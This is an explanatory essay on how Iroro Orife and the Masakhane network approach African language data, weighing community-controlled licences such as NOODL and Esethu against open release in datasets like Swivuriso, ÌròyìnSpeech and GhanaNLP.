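# Iroro Orife and Masakhane on data sovereignty and community-governed AI

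## What Orife and Masakhane have said about language data

Masakhane is a network of mostly African researchers who build language technology for African languages. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Iroro Orife is an engineer and speech researcher who works on Yorùbá and other Nigerian languages and co-wrote several of Masakhane's early papers. Both are usually associated with the view that a language's speakers should control the data made from it and share in the income from that data. It is less clear how far either has stated this view, and their texts need to be read separately.

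Orife and Masakhane work in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle written or spoken language. These systems learn from examples, which are scarce in most African languages. Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has little digital text, speech or annotated data. Yorùbá is considered low-resource even though it has more than 40 million speakers.

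### Masakhane's aims and values

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting of African machine-learning researchers. In *Masakhane*, a short founding paper, Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) explained why they thought Africa needed the community. The continent has 2,144 of the world's 7,111 living languages, yet only 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations at the 2019 ACL conferences, the field's main ones, were African. They attributed part of the problem to "opaqueness", since the little existing work was in closed journals or private collections, where other researchers could not check it or build on it.

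They gave the network three aims. For Africa, it would build a community of NLP researchers and so help to preserve languages and make them more visible. For the NLP field, it would supply data sets, tools and new research problems. For researchers elsewhere, it would work out how to do distributed research well, so that other new communities could copy the method. They called the whole effort "open-source", which accurately describes how it worked. Members shared a notebook of ready-made code that ran on free Google hardware, along with a parallel corpus, meaning sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. Anyone, with or without a degree, could pick a language, train a translation model and publish the data, code and results. By 14 February 2020, the network had 144 participants from 17 African countries and two countries outside Africa, and 25 of them had published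 results for 28 languages.

The founding paper does not discuss data ownership or sovereignty, and its complaint is that too little is open. The phrase "data sovereignty" appears in a list of values on the network's website, on a page that also mentions events from later in 2020. Masakhane says there that Africans should be able to decide what data represents their communities, "retain ultimate ownership of that data, and know how it is used". A separate value, "ownership", holds that Africans should drive the research process, not merely watch it or supply data. This is the idea behind participatory research, in which the people concerned help to set the questions and do the work. Its opposite is extractive research, which takes data from a community and returns little control, credit or benefit. Masakhane calls such research from the Global North "parachute research", and outsiders who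 propose it are unlikely to find many willing partners.

The same list includes "openness" and "reproducibility". Under these headings the members oppose putting African data behind paywalls that Africans cannot afford, and they promise to publish their own code and data for others to build on.

These commitments can conflict. Suppose a team publishes a dataset under CC BY, a common open licence that lets anyone copy, alter or sell the material if they give credit. The team keeps the copyright, and so keeps "ultimate ownership" in a legal sense. But it can't refuse users or require them to report back, so it loses most of its say over how the data is used and most of its knowledge of that use. Under CC0, which attaches no conditions, it gives up ownership too. Masakhane's page has no rule for such cases. One proposed solution is a tiered licence, whose terms depend on the user. The Nwulite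 Obodo Open Data License, the subject of Open Future's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), is a tiered licence for African language datasets.

The data-sovereignty value also makes no claim to money, so it does not require benefit-sharing, in which those who profit from data must return something of value to its source. Elsewhere on the page, Masakhane does ask that companies hire Africans to develop African NLP products and that technology from the Global North bring clear benefit to Africa. The value names "Africans" as the owner, but does not specify whether the speakers of Isoko, the Nigerian state or a continental foundation should decide what happens to Isoko text.

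### The network today

Masakhane says on its website that it has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries. In its self-description in Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*, written for an arts-and-technology prize, it says it has over 1,000 researchers from more than 50 countries. Joining takes little more than accepting a code of conduct, so both figures are probably best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

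Masakhane's funding has clearly changed. The network now has a legal body in Kilifi, Kenya, to which the Gates Foundation awarded $4,998,785 over 40 months (*Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). That body is the base for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which develops datasets and models. Chenai Chair, who leads the hub, previously worked on Mozilla's speech-collection programme in East Africa and founded a data-rights initiative.

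The Hub also awards grants through LINGUA Africa, a partnership with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org that offered up to $250,000 per project. In August 2026 the programme picked 26 projects from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, included dialects and sign languages in the language count. American philanthropies and companies therefore fund much of the work of a network that wants Africans to own their data. Whether this gives the funders any control over the data depends on the terms of each grant.

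### Orife's Yorùbá work

Orife publishes from the Niger-Volta Language Technologies Institute, which works on speech recognition and translation for West African languages. The institute's GitHub page lists its location as "Naija, Germany, Yankee → International" and hosts 25 repositories of code and data.

Orife's first paper in this record, *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (2018), deals with spelling. Written Yorùbá marks tone with accents and some sounds with dots under letters. These marks can change a word's meaning: *gbà* is "spread", *gba* "accept", and *gbá* "hit". Most people type without the marks because their devices make them awkward to enter. In the paper's corpus of about a million words, some 85% of the words carried at least one mark, and 32% of the distinct unmarked spellings had two or more correct marked forms.

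Orife treated the repair as a translation problem. He used software to strip the marks from correctly written text, then trained neural networks to turn the stripped version back into the original. The best model restored 95.4% of words correctly on held-out text. Earlier attempts at the full task had reached between 70% and 77%, but Orife pointed out that none of their test data was public, so the systems couldn't be compared properly. He released his own datasets, models and code.

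The text was mostly scripture, with 910,401 words from an online Bible, 50,202 from a current-events blog and 24,868 from an existing speech corpus. Orife wrote that he had obtained the Bible and blog text "by web-crawling". In web-crawling, software gathers text automatically from web pages, usually from many sites at once and with another program sorting it by language. Orife crawled two sites, which he chose because they used full diacritics.

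In the notes to *yoruba-text*, a related public collection, Orife, Fasubaa and Wahab (2018) stated that the text "has been gathered with permission from online sources". Text can be crawled with permission, and many collectors don't ask for it. However, they did not record who gave the permission. It was probably the websites' publishers, in which case they consented as rights-holders, and their consent is not evidence of what Yorùbá speakers at large would have wanted. The collection carries the GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to keep it under the same terms.

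In *Improving Yorùbá Diacritic Restoration*, Orife, Adélaní and colleagues (2020) tested the 2018 approach on modern journalism and found that a model trained on the Bible got 58% of words wrong. They then added proverbs, interviews, short stories, books scanned from personal libraries, and JW300, a corpus made from Jehovah's Witnesses magazines, to the training data. The error rate fell to about 20%. With all the additions except JW300, it was about 32%.

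One expert needed two weeks of part-time work to correct a scanned novel of 20,038 words, while JW300 supplied 11.5 million words ready-made. That difference in effort is a difficulty for anyone who prefers carefully made data to scraped data. The team's stated aim was an ecosystem of "Yorùbá-first" language technologies that would encourage everyday use of the correct spelling.

Other researchers have built on these releases. In *Yo-ByT5*, Gali and Muhammad (2026) credit Orife with early neural work on the task and with releasing the models and data. Their system gets about 10% of marked letters wrong on a test set drawn from several domains, compared with 28% for a general-purpose open-weight model of 120 billion parameters. They ran only that one general-purpose model, once and with one prompt, so the comparison does not show how the strongest current systems would do. Biblical text still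 makes up about 78% of their training data.

### The Edoid paper

Orife wrote his most political paper, *Towards Neural Machine Translation for Edoid Languages* (2020), alone. For it, he built models that translate from English into Èdó, Ésán, Urhobo and Isoko, four languages of southern Nigeria for which he knew of no earlier computational work.

Orife began by noting that many Nigerian languages have lost prestige to English and Nigerian Pidgin, especially among young people. For tens of millions of speakers, he argued, language inequality means unequal access to information, health care and security, and less participation in political and civic life. In his view, technology makes this worse because only "the most highly resourced (i.e. colonial) languages" become the medium of economic advancement. He suggested that machine translation could help speakers of minority languages regain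 access and help document languages close to extinction.

This is an argument about access. The harm is exclusion, and the remedy is working technology that people can use. Orife did not add a premise that would extend the argument to ownership, such as that whoever owns the data will later be able to shut speakers out again. He described JW300, his source of training text, as a public dataset, and put his data, models and settings on GitHub.

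His results show how scarce data affects a translation system. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. The figures below are for models with subword tokenization, which breaks words into common fragments so that a system can handle words that were rare in its training data.

| Language | Training sentences | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ésán | 4,128 | 6.25 |
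| Èdó | 10,188 | 12.49 |
| Urhobo | 25,610 | 28.82 |
| Isoko | 214,546 | 38.05 |

A BLEU score of 6 is close to useless. Given an English sentence about growing up in Graz, Austria, the Ésán model produced a repetitive line that mentioned neither the city nor the country. The trend is clear, but the individual scores are unreliable. Urhobo scored 28.82 on the test sentences and only 15.91 on the development set. The test sentences also came from the same religious magazines as the training text, so even Isoko's score of 38 doesn't mean the model would translate a clinic leaflet well.

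Isoko had about fifty times as much text as Ésán, presumably because a religious publisher had translated more into it. This suggests that how well a machine could handle a Nigerian language in 2020 depended heavily on how much others had published in that language.

### ÌròyìnSpeech

Orife ended the Edoid paper by remarking that languages with mainly oral traditions would gain most from speech technology. His largest contribution to that field is to a Yorùbá corpus. *ÌròyìnSpeech* (Ógúnrèmí, Túbòsún and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2024) describes about 42 hours of recorded speech, made to provide modern, secular Yorùbá material alongside the Bible recordings. Eighty volunteers each read 250 sentences in a studio. The team also gave 5,000 sentences to Common Voice, Mozilla's public platform for donated speech, where another 108 volunteers recorded six hours. The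 abstract lists those six hours in addition to the 42, but the paper's breakdown includes them in the total, which leaves about 36 hours of studio speech.

All the volunteers consented, and the studio readers received "a token gift". The linguist Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, who led the project, also mentions a small honorarium in Imminent's *Making Machines Speak Yorùbá*. Sessions lasted one hour according to the paper, but Túbọ̀sún says the same 250 lines took three to four hours, which would make the gift smaller relative to the work. The project ran on a €20,000 grant from Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, and the team members drew no direct pay either. Túbọ̀sún hoped the corpus would help people making "commercial or research products", so at that stage he saw reuse by companies as a success.

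The team first announced the text under CC BY 4.0. When Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues released the sentences in full in *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026), they chose CC BY-NC 4.0, which bars commercial use. About 11,000 of the sentences had come from two earlier collections, one of them Masakhane's MasakhaNER 2.0, and both turned out to carry non-commercial terms. After months of splitting and rewriting, nobody could reliably separate that material from the rest. Sentences that had already gone to Common Voice remain there under CC0, free for any purpose, even if the corpus licence restricts the same sentences. The audio is available separately, under licence, from the European distributor ELRA.

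Licensing confusion of this kind is probably common. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) finds that Creative Commons licences dominate African-language corpora, but that the corpora's makers rarely apply the rules for combining licences. The ÌròyìnSpeech team tightened its terms to respect other people's licences and did not appeal to the rights of Yorùbá speakers.

### Which views are whose

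Orife built the recording application for ÌròyìnSpeech, wrote validation scripts and processed the data. Túbọ̀sún and David Adelani are credited with the concept, so it would be wrong to treat the licence as Orife's personal statement. The larger collaborations are even weaker evidence of his own views. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Iroro Orife*, lists him on a 2020 paper about participatory research, a 2021 dataset of names in ten African languages and a 2022 audit of web-crawled text, each with dozens of authors.

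Orife is the first person named on the founding paper only by chance. Its 25 named authors listed themselves in random order to protest the status given to first authors, and they put the symbol ∀ ("for all") before their names to represent the community.

Of the texts here, only the 2018 Yorùbá paper and the Edoid paper present Orife's views alone. In them he argues for access and open release, and calls the dominance of well-resourced languages colonial. His published papers do not set out a doctrine of data sovereignty. That phrase and its claim to ultimate ownership come from Masakhane as a body. Orife may well agree with the claim, since he helped build the network.

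## The case for control by language communities

In the papers he wrote alone, Orife argued for access to language technology. The argument for control came from larger groups, and much of it starts from *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate et al., 2020), which Orife wrote with more than forty other Masakhane members. They asked why languages with millions of speakers have so little data, and looked for historical as well as engineering causes.

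They called "low-resourced" status a symptom of wider problems in a society. For example, they wrote that colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, which left those languages with fewer books. They also wrote that few people from poor and oppressed societies reach doctoral study, so few researchers speak those societies' languages. For the first example they cited the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who argued that colonial rule worked partly by teaching people to look down on their own languages. But it was the government of independent Kenya, not a colonial one, that detained Ngũgĩ in 1977, after he co-wrote a play in Gikuyu.

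Their Wikipedia counts from May 2020 show that the amount of text in a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Zulu had 27.8 million speakers and 2,219 articles. Afrikaans, which the South African state favoured for decades, had 17.5 million speakers and 91,002 articles. Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles. If exclusion caused the shortage, having outsiders gather more text would not remove the cause.

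### What goes wrong without speakers

Nekoto and colleagues divided a translation project into six roles and asked what happens to each when a language's speakers are absent or lack the means to take part.

| Role | Task | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Use translations and create demand for them | They find little online in their language, so demand stays low |
| Content creators | Write or record original material | They lack suitable keyboards or internet access |
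| Translators | Put that material into another language | They produce small collections on narrow subjects, often religious |
| Curators | Select and check the data | Outsiders can't find good sources or spot mismatched sentences |
| Technologists | Build the models | They apply methods that don't suit the language or the available computers |
| Evaluators | Judge the output | They fall back on automatic scores because they can't read it |

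English and French have people in every role, and each group's work helps the others. More text leads to better systems, which encourage more translation and so produce more text, but this cycle never started for most African languages.

To remedy this, the paper proposes that people in these roles should speak the language or come from a country where it is spoken. Where that is impossible, people with local knowledge and people with technical knowledge should at least teach each other. The paper distinguishes this from crowd-sourcing, in which participants only supply data. Masakhane did not fix its members' roles, so someone who joined to translate teaching material could end up training models.

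Within about a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, published models with test scores for others to beat. These covered translation from English into 39 African languages and from French into two more. Members also began collecting new data. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to record and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers, and a translator in South Africa's parliament helped a technologist access public records that were hard to find in internal tools.

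The human evaluation is the best evidence in the paper that speakers matter. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, covering nine languages. (The abstract says a third of the benchmark languages, but nine out of 41 is under a quarter.) The Igbo and Yorùbá models had almost the same amount of training text and similar automatic scores on religious magazines, 35 and 39 BLEU. The volunteers corrected the models' translations of a COVID-19 survey, and the team measured how closely each model's output matched the corrected version. Igbo scored 12 and Yorùbá 86. Igbo has many dialects, the training text mixed them, and the evaluator had to settle on one.

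These scores are rough because most languages had only one evaluator, and the two who corrected Hausa agreed only moderately. A lenient corrector may have raised Yorùbá's score of 86. Still, the magazine test did not reveal the Igbo problem, and a team without an Igbo reader would probably have published the score of 35.

The study shows that a volunteer network can do this work, but it had no well-funded outside team for comparison, so it doesn't show that the network did better than such a team would have. The participants trained most of their models on JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses magazines, and put their data, models and code online for anyone to use. Participation gave them a say in the research but no legal control over how others used the results.

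### From participation to sovereignty

Writers in the decolonial tradition, who study how colonial relations outlast colonial rule, also argue for ownership. In *African Data Ethics*, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) drew six principles from 50 documents on African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and computing. Many of the documents compare data with the raw materials that colonised and enslaved people had to extract for industries elsewhere. On this view, Africans now supply data and labour, while companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI get most of the benefit. Because the continent lacks computing infrastructure, its researchers also accept unfair terms from the organisations that have it.

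Barrett and colleagues report that their sources treat ownership as the key to "data self-determination", one of the six principles. They recommend that African researchers demand terms for sharing data and refuse to work with anyone who won't honour them. This supplies the premise about ownership that Orife's Edoid paper lacked.

The framework summarises published scholarship, which may differ from what speakers of Isoko or Dholuo would say. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge their distance from the subject. They work at US institutions, and the lead author is a Jamaican-American who speaks only English. Their sources are also wary of African governments, some of which have shut down the internet or bought surveillance technology. This is a reason not to treat the state as the natural owner of its citizens' language data.

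The Masakhane African Languages Hub set out its own version in 2026, in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. It defined linguistic sovereignty as the ability of African languages to thrive digitally "with local ownership and control". It based this on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that people are persons through their relations with others, and concluded that language data expresses a community's identity and should not be harvested like a commodity. The Hub also wants Africa to have its own infrastructure, including language models that work with poor connectivity and unreliable power.

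This goes well beyond the short value on Masakhane's website. The Hub now asks for fair compensation, access to the resulting technology and "a clear say in how resulting assets are used". It also wants collectors to explain themselves in a language that participants understand, and to use data only for the purposes to which participants agreed. The last demand is hard to reconcile with ordinary open licences, because a collector who has promised a speaker to use a recording only for health research can't keep that promise after releasing the recording under CC BY or CC0. The statement doesn't resolve this conflict, though the Hub describes its own LINGUA Africa programme as connecting "open language resources" to practical uses. Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way* offers templates for consent, licensing and governance.

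### Why copyright gives speakers little

A community that wants to set terms first needs a legal right to do so. In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, Melissa Omino, who directs the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Kenya, explains that when a collector records people speaking in a community, the recording is a copyrighted work and "whoever who has made the recording owns the copyright". Copyright covers particular works, so nobody owns a language such as Dholuo, and the people recorded generally have no copyright in the recording. They may have rights under privacy law or a consent form, but those mostly protect individuals and give the language group no collective power.

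The collector can then release the recording on any terms. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, says in the same source that communities end up paying for products built on data they helped create. Okorie and Omino (2025) illustrate this with a story in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. Four African researchers and their collaborators build a corpus for 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A large technology company uses it to make a translation tool, then sells the tool at a price local schools and start-ups can't afford.

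The story is meant to show that giving everyone the same terms favours users with more resources. A start-up in Nairobi and a multinational may download the corpus on the same day, but only the multinational has the computers, staff and capital to build a product quickly. Open Future adds that this product may take the market before any local rival is ready. In support, Okorie and Omino cite *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not treat blind readers as if they were in the same position as sighted readers.

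The analogy is imperfect because the court in *Blind SA* removed a barrier for people who were worse off, whereas Okorie and Omino want to add a condition for people who are better off. Their story is also a composite, drawn from conversations with African researchers between 2019 and 2024, and they don't name a real product that followed this course. The story is good evidence of what dataset makers fear, and the mechanism is plausible, but it can't show how often the harm occurs.

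The fear has held back at least one dataset. A project in Namibia, led by Wilhelmina Nekoto, produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo with very little data, along with English translations. According to *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), which Nekoto co-wrote, the team could not release the data because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit its creators. A non-commercial Creative Commons licence would have shut out all companies, including Namibian ones, and brought in no money.

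Some collectors handle this through separate agreements. The Nigerian organisation Lanafrica lets researchers use NaijaVoices, a dataset of more than 1,800 hours of recorded speech, for free, but requires commercial users to sign agreements that return support to the language communities. Two recent licences are meant to provide standard terms for such arrangements.

### NOODL

Okorie, Omino and their collaborators launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar in September 2024. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community. The licence keeps two Creative Commons conditions. Users must credit the makers, and anyone who adapts the data must release the new version under the same terms, a condition called "share-alike". The licence also divides users by country.

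Users in developing countries, meaning any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, pay nothing, so a Brazilian company has the same free access as a Kenyan one. Before using the data, users in high-income countries must provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing time, training or a share in the work. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* adds that anyone passing data to a high-income country must verify the recipient's location. A user who breaks the terms loses all rights but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days.

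Accounts of the licence differ on whether African users may sell what they build. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries, and that "they cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets" to their own communities. CIPIT describes the same limit, but Open Future finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On the drafters' account, a Kenyan start-up with a Dholuo dictation app could not sell it to Dholuo speakers in Kenya. That would spare the community from paying for its own data, but it would also close the most obvious market to the local firms that the licence is meant to help.

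The income test also has an awkward result. When Open Future analyzed NOODL in April 2026, China's AI companies owed nothing under it, while a small university in Portugal would have had to negotiate. If China moved into the high-income group, its users would still have five years to comply.

The licence itself doesn't give speakers a vote either. The "Dataset Provider", usually whoever collected the data, grants the rights and names the benefit. Omino says that a large technology company would have to negotiate "with the AI developers who collected the data". NOODL's creators expect the provider to consult the community, and they supply a form on which contributors can record who did what and agree on percentage shares. But the legal basis is still the collector's copyright, and a careless collector could use NOODL without asking any speakers what they wanted.

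The first project to adopt NOODL was a pilot at Maseno University in Kenya with the Mozilla Foundation. Its organisers thought that people with a history of being exploited might not want to give their data to foreign companies for free. Contributors to the project's Dholuo speech dataset discussed the options in workshops and chose NOODL. The dataset came out in December 2025 (Mozilla Data Collective, *DhoNam*, 2025). The organisers consulted people already involved in the project, a small fraction of the roughly five million Dholuo speakers.

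Few projects beyond Maseno use NOODL. Open Future, in a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, described it as one licence applied to one dataset, but at least one other dataset uses it. In *Mafoko*, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) applied it to some 25,000 entries from South African terminology lists, though they had to release one robotics glossary separately because its existing licence was incompatible. The terminology lists came mainly from government departments and universities, so it is less obvious which community a foreign company should repay.

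Okorie and Omino concede that enforcement is difficult. Once a dataset is public, its makers may be unable to trace a company that takes it, let alone sue. They suggest that governments set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Omino responds to the complaint that NOODL closes off a commons by saying that communities do want to share, but that openness in its present form is harming them. NOODL's supporters see the extra negotiation as useful because a company has to talk to people it could otherwise ignore.

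### Esethu

The South African company Lelapa AI objected to NOODL's dividing line. Some of its researchers argued that power is also unequal within the Global South, and that the line should separate Africa from everywhere else. Lelapa built its own licence on that basis with the speech-data company Way With Words and a research group at the University of Pretoria. ITWeb reported the launch in February 2025 (*Lelapa AI intros framework prioritising African languages*).

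The licence came with a dataset of ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Eight speakers, four men and four women, recorded themselves reading from a South African government magazine, mostly on their own laptops and phones. Rajab and colleagues trained an existing speech-recognition model on about eight hours of the recordings, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. They tested it on only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the data is evidently usable.

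Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence. Commercial users have to apply for a second licence. African entities pay no fee for it, but they still have to apply.

An entity counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates outside Africa but its largest shareholding is African. Rajab and colleagues added the second condition to include Africans abroad. The first condition doesn't restrict who owns the shares, so a wholly foreign-owned company with its headquarters in Johannesburg would appear to qualify.

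All commercial proceeds must go towards producing more datasets, a firmer promise than NOODL's, which leaves the benefit to negotiation. The contract names isiXhosa first but lets the parties agree to spend the money on other African languages, so isiXhosa speakers have no guarantee of receiving it. They aren't parties to the contract either. The eight readers received what the Esethu paper calls a fair rate. The paper says that "the data curators remain stewards of the dataset", so in practice the companies that collected the speech control it on the community's behalf. Barrett and colleagues warn that projects can pass off any set of stakeholders as "the community", and the Esethu paper describes no body through which isiXhosa speakers could overrule the curators.

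Lelapa AI's *A Global First* promises "a self-sustaining ecosystem" in which fees from foreign companies pay for new data. The paper projects that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. It assumes monthly licensing revenue that starts at 1% of the original creation cost and rises by 20% each quarter. Over a year that comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16.1% of the original cost.

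At the original cost per hour, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours of speech, bringing the dataset to 11.6 hours by the end of the year. The projection fails even under more generous assumptions. The total would be about 11.7 hours if revenue also rose in proportion to the size of the dataset, or about 14 if revenue grew by 20% every month instead of every quarter. To buy the other 883 hours at the original price, the licence would have to earn 88 times what the dataset cost to make, or roughly 550 times the assumed revenue.

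Costs per hour might fall as the project grew, but not by nearly that much. Rajab and colleagues give no price per hour, licence fee or number of customers that would close the gap. They also describe the growth as "approximately 50fold", although going from 10 to 893 hours is an 89-fold increase. The projection includes 700 speakers by the end of the year, who would supply 875 hours at the original average of 75 minutes each. The 893-hour figure may therefore have been derived from the number of speakers, without checking whether the revenue could pay them.

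Rajab and colleagues published the paper at the ACL conference in July 2025. Neither it nor Lelapa's announcement reports any licensing income, and a small isiXhosa dataset may never attract many paying customers. A defender of the licence could fairly answer that even 1.6 hours of paid work a year is more than CC BY would oblige a foreign company to fund. But this argument depends on a company choosing to pay for ten hours of speech when it could look for isiXhosa recordings elsewhere.

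## The case for open release and large-scale collection

Companies that disliked Esethu's terms soon had another source of isiXhosa speech. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3,000 hours of recordings in seven South African languages, including 504 hours of isiXhosa, roughly fifty times as much as the Esethu dataset holds. The Swivuriso recordings have a CC BY licence, so anyone can use them commercially for free.

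The team behind it includes well-known advocates of community control. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Chijioke Okorie helped create NOODL, and three more authors work for Way With Words, Lelapa's partner on Esethu. African researchers like these have made much of the case for open data and have also written some of the objections to it.

### Why researchers share their data

If a language has only a few datasets, losing one does a lot of damage. The usual example is JW300, the religious corpus behind most of Masakhane's early models, which its copyright holder withdrew. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, wrote that the withdrawal had "a major impact" on the field. They also report that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for language data, it said they would need a licensing deal first because models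 trained on the data might make money. Groups with little money, such as Masakhane and GhanaNLP, got around such obstacles by sharing what they had.

Publicly funded glossaries show the same problem. In *Mafoko*, Marivate and colleagues found that two South African university term banks had gone offline by July 2025, and the team had only a partial backup of one. Another university's glossary allowed searches but no downloads. Such lists are useful for translation. In a test on 20 sentences of school mathematics, adding the right terms to the prompt raised a small OpenAI model's English-to-Tshivenda score from 7 to 13 BLEU, which is still poor.

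Pooling recordings also helps. When Marivate and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model on 50 hours of isiXhosa, it got 39.6% of words wrong, compared with 24.2% when they used 250 hours, though results for Tshivenda stopped improving after 150 hours. Five teams with 50 hours each would therefore probably do better by combining their recordings, if their licences allowed it.

Tiered licences make this harder. For example, a glossary under NOODL and one under CC BY-SA can't be merged into a single release, because both licences are share-alike and each requires the merged glossary to carry its own terms. *Mafoko* had this problem with its robotics glossary. It may also have it with 85 AI terms from a Google collection under CC BY-SA, since it lists only the robotics glossary as an exception.

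Negotiating agreements is also a burden. A European university that wanted ten NOODL datasets could need ten agreements. A multinational has lawyers for this, but a small university or charity may give up. Okorie and Omino's point that identical terms favour the strong therefore also applies to negotiated terms. CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?* reports that funders at a July 2025 workshop worried that NOODL and Esethu would be hard to scale and would create bureaucracy.

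Open data also lets other people check results. Orife lacked such data when he wanted to compare Yorùbá systems. The Swivuriso team could compare their collection with NCHLT, an older South African speech corpus, because NCHLT was available under a CC BY licence. They trained one copy of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech-recognition model, on each collection and tested each copy on both collections.

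| Training data | Words wrong on Swivuriso | Words wrong on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

A team that had only NCHLT would have reported 14% without knowing how badly its model handled more varied speech. Lombard, Aina and colleagues took the same approach to text in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, releasing a South African corpus with a filtering procedure that others can rerun.

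But checking a result requires access to the data, not a right to sell products made from it, so a non-commercial licence would serve a researcher in Berlin as well as CC BY. The reproducibility argument counts against private data and, to a lesser extent, against NOODL, which requires even academic users in rich countries to provide a benefit first.

### Three datasets and their terms

Swivuriso is the South African part of African Next Voices, which recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026). That is about $240 an hour, though the full cost was higher because Meta also funded the South African team. Speakers signed consent contracts and received payment, and language teams wrote the conversation prompts directly in their own languages. This model, in which a funder pays once before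 release, has produced far more speech than Esethu's licence fees are likely to, but speakers have no claim on later profits.

Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY to promote open access and valued its legal certainty. In the same paper, they wrote that open licences "often fail to address issues like local agency" and that applying the same licence everywhere can undermine community ownership. They concluded that dataset makers should no longer just declare a standard licence, but also explain how they treat the community.

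Their own safeguard, an ethical-use statement that restricts voice cloning, is weak because, as they note, CC BY forbids additional legal restrictions. The statement probably works only as a request, and a speaker whose voice was cloned would have to rely on privacy law.

For *Mafoko*, the same Pretoria lab chose NOODL because standard licences don't account for differences in power. NOODL gives the lab some leverage over foreign companies but makes reuse harder. Marivate and colleagues expected that institutions used to Creative Commons might hesitate over an unfamiliar licence. They also urged other glossary owners to adopt "clear, permissive licenses", even though their own project had not adopted one. But if those owners had all chosen NOODL too, the lab could have used their lists for free, since South Africa is not a high-income country.

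GhanaNLP, a volunteer group with funding from Google, took a third approach by releasing its data publicly but restricting commercial use. In *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026) released 41,513 sentence pairs matching English with Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga and Kusaal. The licence is CC BY-NC-SA, with an added ban on military use. Companies must ask GhanaNLP for a separate paid licence, and it decides each request individually.

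| User | Swivuriso (CC BY) | *Mafoko* (NOODL) | GhanaNLP (CC BY-NC-SA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university | Free | Must agree a benefit | Free |
| Ghanaian start-up selling an app | Free | Free, but accounts differ on sales at home | Needs permission |
| US technology company | Free | Must agree a benefit | Needs permission |

Deciding case by case lets GhanaNLP turn down a buyer it distrusts and offer easier terms to a local firm. But an applicant can't know the answer or the price in advance, and the people deciding have an interest in the outcome. The data trains Khaya AI, a translation service, and five of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the company of that name, so a Ghanaian start-up that wanted to compete with Khaya would have to ask them for the data.

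The non-commercial condition may not apply to every translation either. Much of the source text came from Wikipedia, whose licence allows commercial use and requires adaptations to allow it too. Gyamfi and colleagues did not record a source for each sentence, so a user can't easily tell which translations this affects. The ÌròyìnSpeech team had the reverse problem, because the corpus they had meant to release openly contained text restricted to non-commercial use.

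### The argument over CC0

Mozilla releases the Common Voice recordings under CC0. Participants in a 2025 Internet Governance Forum session, *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, discussed the licence's effects on African language communities. The moderator, Mark Irura of the Mozilla Foundation, said Common Voice had more than 30,000 hours of recordings in over 180 languages, but that contributors' feelings had changed.

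Lilian Wanzare, a computational linguist at Maseno University, thought that open sharing and benefit-sharing could coexist, and that no one licence would suit everyone. One speaker said that villagers first responded to questions about AI with "it is just my language", but became interested once they heard what it could do. The captions credit this answer to someone other than Wanzare, but it fits her work with Mozilla.

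Melissa Omino distinguished the speakers who had preserved a language from the developers who turned it into data, and said the speakers should get the benefits. Most of the communities Omino had consulted wanted something lasting that everyone could use rather than royalties. Omino also wanted the communities to be able to veto harmful uses, and repeated the worry that open data lets large companies crowd out local ones.

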